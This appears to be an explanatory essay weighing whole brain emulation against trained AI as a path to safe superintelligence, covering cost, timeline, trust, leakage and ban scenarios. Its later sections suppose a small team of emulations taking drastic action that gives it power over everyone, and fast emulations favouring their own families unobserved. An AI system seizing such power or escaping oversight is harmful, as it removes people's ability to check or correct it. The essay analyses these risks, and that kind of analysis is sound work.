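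The costs could turn out very different. The memo cites an earlier estimate that the brain's useful computation needs only about a thousandth of the processing power of a detailed simulation. If engineers could reach that limit and the cost fell in proportion, running Ana would cost about $40 an hour. But they would have to replace much of her biology with something simpler and show that her values had survived. The memo's figures cover only emulations and are back-of-the-envelope estimates, which its author made with extensive help from a language model. A behavioural copy can run on the same chips as any chatbot, so its cost is less in doubt than whether it has the person's values.

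### Arriving after AGI

Schons thinks that emulations of simple organisms, such as fruit flies or fish larvae, could arrive within years. The memo quotes his guess that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s, provided that emulations of much smaller brains succeed first. He adds that it could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so the first human emulation would probably come after AGI.

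AGI would speed up the research, but it couldn't make brain tissue react faster. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can measure how they learn. Researchers would then have to scan and test at least one mouse, which might take two to four months, and scanning a person would take another two to four. The memo estimates about six months in total if nearly everything works the first time, but more realistically over a year. By then AI systems would have had another year to improve, and Ana might be one of the less capable minds on the network when she woke up.

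The memo also argues that trained models are easier to trust, because researchers can see more of what goes on inside them and will have put far more work into designing and testing them. This advantage comes mainly from researchers' practice with such models. Engineers could record every simulated neuron in Ana's emulation too, but they would have few tools for interpreting the recordings, and retraining her a thousand times to see what changed would mean doing to her what OpenMind did to Emma. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that access to every number inside today's models hasn't given anyone a theory of how they think. Better access is therefore only a modest reason to trust a trained model, and the advantage could shrink if researchers learned to read brains as well as they read networks.

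The memo considers whether an emulation could at least be a specimen for researchers to study while they align other systems. It argues that language models already contain a rich picture of human values, and that researchers can interview living people without killing them. But a system can accurately describe Ana's concern for strangers without sharing it, so researchers might still learn something from a working specimen that they couldn't learn from interviewing her.

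### What partial brains could do for other AI

An attempt to copy Ana could do harm even if it failed. Researchers will have partial emulations, which reproduce some of a brain's abilities, long before anybody can emulate a whole person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that other developers would take these and train them into powerful systems that don't have any particular person's values. For example, a company might copy the learning machinery from an emulated mouse cortex, enlarge it many times and train it to be useful. This would be easier if the emulation's builders had used machine learning to fill gaps in it, because they would already have shown how to combine the two.

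One commenter replies that such leaks hardly matter, because AI companies can easily improve their systems without neuroscience. The commenter thinks that either governments ban that AI research or the companies reach superintelligence anyway. The post's author answers that people who hope an emulation will save the world must believe a human mind can do something important that AI can't yet do. If they're right, anyone who emulates a human mind will first have put that ability, or most of it, into a computer where others can copy it. This is a strong objection to emulation as a way to win a race, but a weaker one against people who want an emulation only for its values.

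Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, agrees that a project to emulate whole people would probably do harm, but defends mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that many small laboratories already study, so a map of the whole brain would reveal little that is both dangerous and new. The deeper regions that produce basic drives contain a few thousand unusual groups of neurons, and researchers characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map could show researchers which groups to study first to learn where compassion comes from. His opponent doubts that this knowledge would help much with alignment, and suspects that publishing the map would make partial emulations easier to build.

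The memo's estimate of the danger is much smaller. It supposes that neuroscience is responsible for about 3% of progress in AI, since most of the advances behind current systems owed it little or nothing, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Together these give

$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \approx 0.8\ \text{days}$$

An extra $100 million would therefore bring AI forward by about a day (range 0.2 to 4 days). This estimate is sensible for ordinary research but less informative about a project that comes close to succeeding. Neuroscience may have contributed little so far because nobody has worked out how a human brain learns. A small grant probably won't change that, so it would do little harm but also wouldn't bring Ana's emulation much closer.

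### Competitors who drop the human design

A commenter on Wyeth's post imagines two corporations, one of which, Corporation A, uses only uploaded people. Corporation B builds minds that can hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a person, and that can split into several thinkers and merge again. B's designers don't care whether the result is still recognisably human.

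B has a large advantage because some of what makes Ana trustworthy also makes her slow. According to the memo, much of the brain's computation goes to functions that abstract thinking doesn't need, and a faithful copy has to run them all. Corporation A could bring Ana's speed closer to that of B's minds by removing her tiredness, her racing heart and her wish to phone her son, but after enough of these cuts A would be competing by B's methods.

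Wyeth suggests several ways A could win. Governments might outlaw B's methods. Emulations might learn to improve themselves with almost no further loss of safety, so that a modest early lead would be enough. They might coordinate once they were more intelligent, or a small team of them might take drastic action that ended the danger.

A modest lead lasts only if the extra cost is close to zero. Suppose A starts with twice B's resources, but B's double every year while A's double every two years. B catches up after two years. Even if A starts with a thousand times as much, B catches up after about twenty years. A small team might work faster by taking drastic action, but it would then have enough power to stop everyone else on Earth, and people would again have to rely on its good character.

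### What a ban on other AI would change

If governments stopped other AI development, much of the memo's case against emulation would weaken. Ana would no longer have to compete on price with systems that could write a report for a few cents. Corporation B would be illegal, and it would matter less that a human emulation took longer to build than an AI.

The memo's low estimate of what emulation research is worth depends heavily on how likely such a ban is. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10% chance that governments could then sustain a ban. If both held, it supposes that having emulations in time would reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. It also supposes that $100 million spent now would bring them forward by about nine days, with a 0.3% chance that those days made the difference between arriving before the ban collapsed and arriving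 after. The whole estimate is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.003 = 0.000003$$

or three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe. Somebody who put the first two chances at 50% instead would get a result 25 times as large. None of these probabilities comes from data, so the calculation is most useful for showing where people disagree.

The ban would also have to last, perhaps for decades if it began before AGI existed. A year or two might be enough if it began later and researchers could use the AGI. Wyeth would welcome a long pause but doubts that one is possible, because governments would have to watch more and more people as chips got cheaper. Wei Dai wants a pause of several decades, partly so that people can raise human intelligence before anyone tries uploading. Researchers could also spend those decades learning to align trained models, so a pause wouldn't necessarily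 favour copying a person.

Emulation research would be harder to allow during a ban on AGI than before one. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* thinks funding it during a ban would be the safest course. The post's author replies that emulation research is itself AGI research, and that each partial emulation would give people who wanted to break the ban something they could use.

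A successful ban would also remove the rival AIs that might have restrained the first emulations. Ana and a few dozen others could be the only minds on Earth thinking five times faster than everyone else, with no competing AI to notice if they began to protect their own families first. A treaty establishing such a ban would also need to specify whom to copy, how fast the copies may run and who can switch them off.
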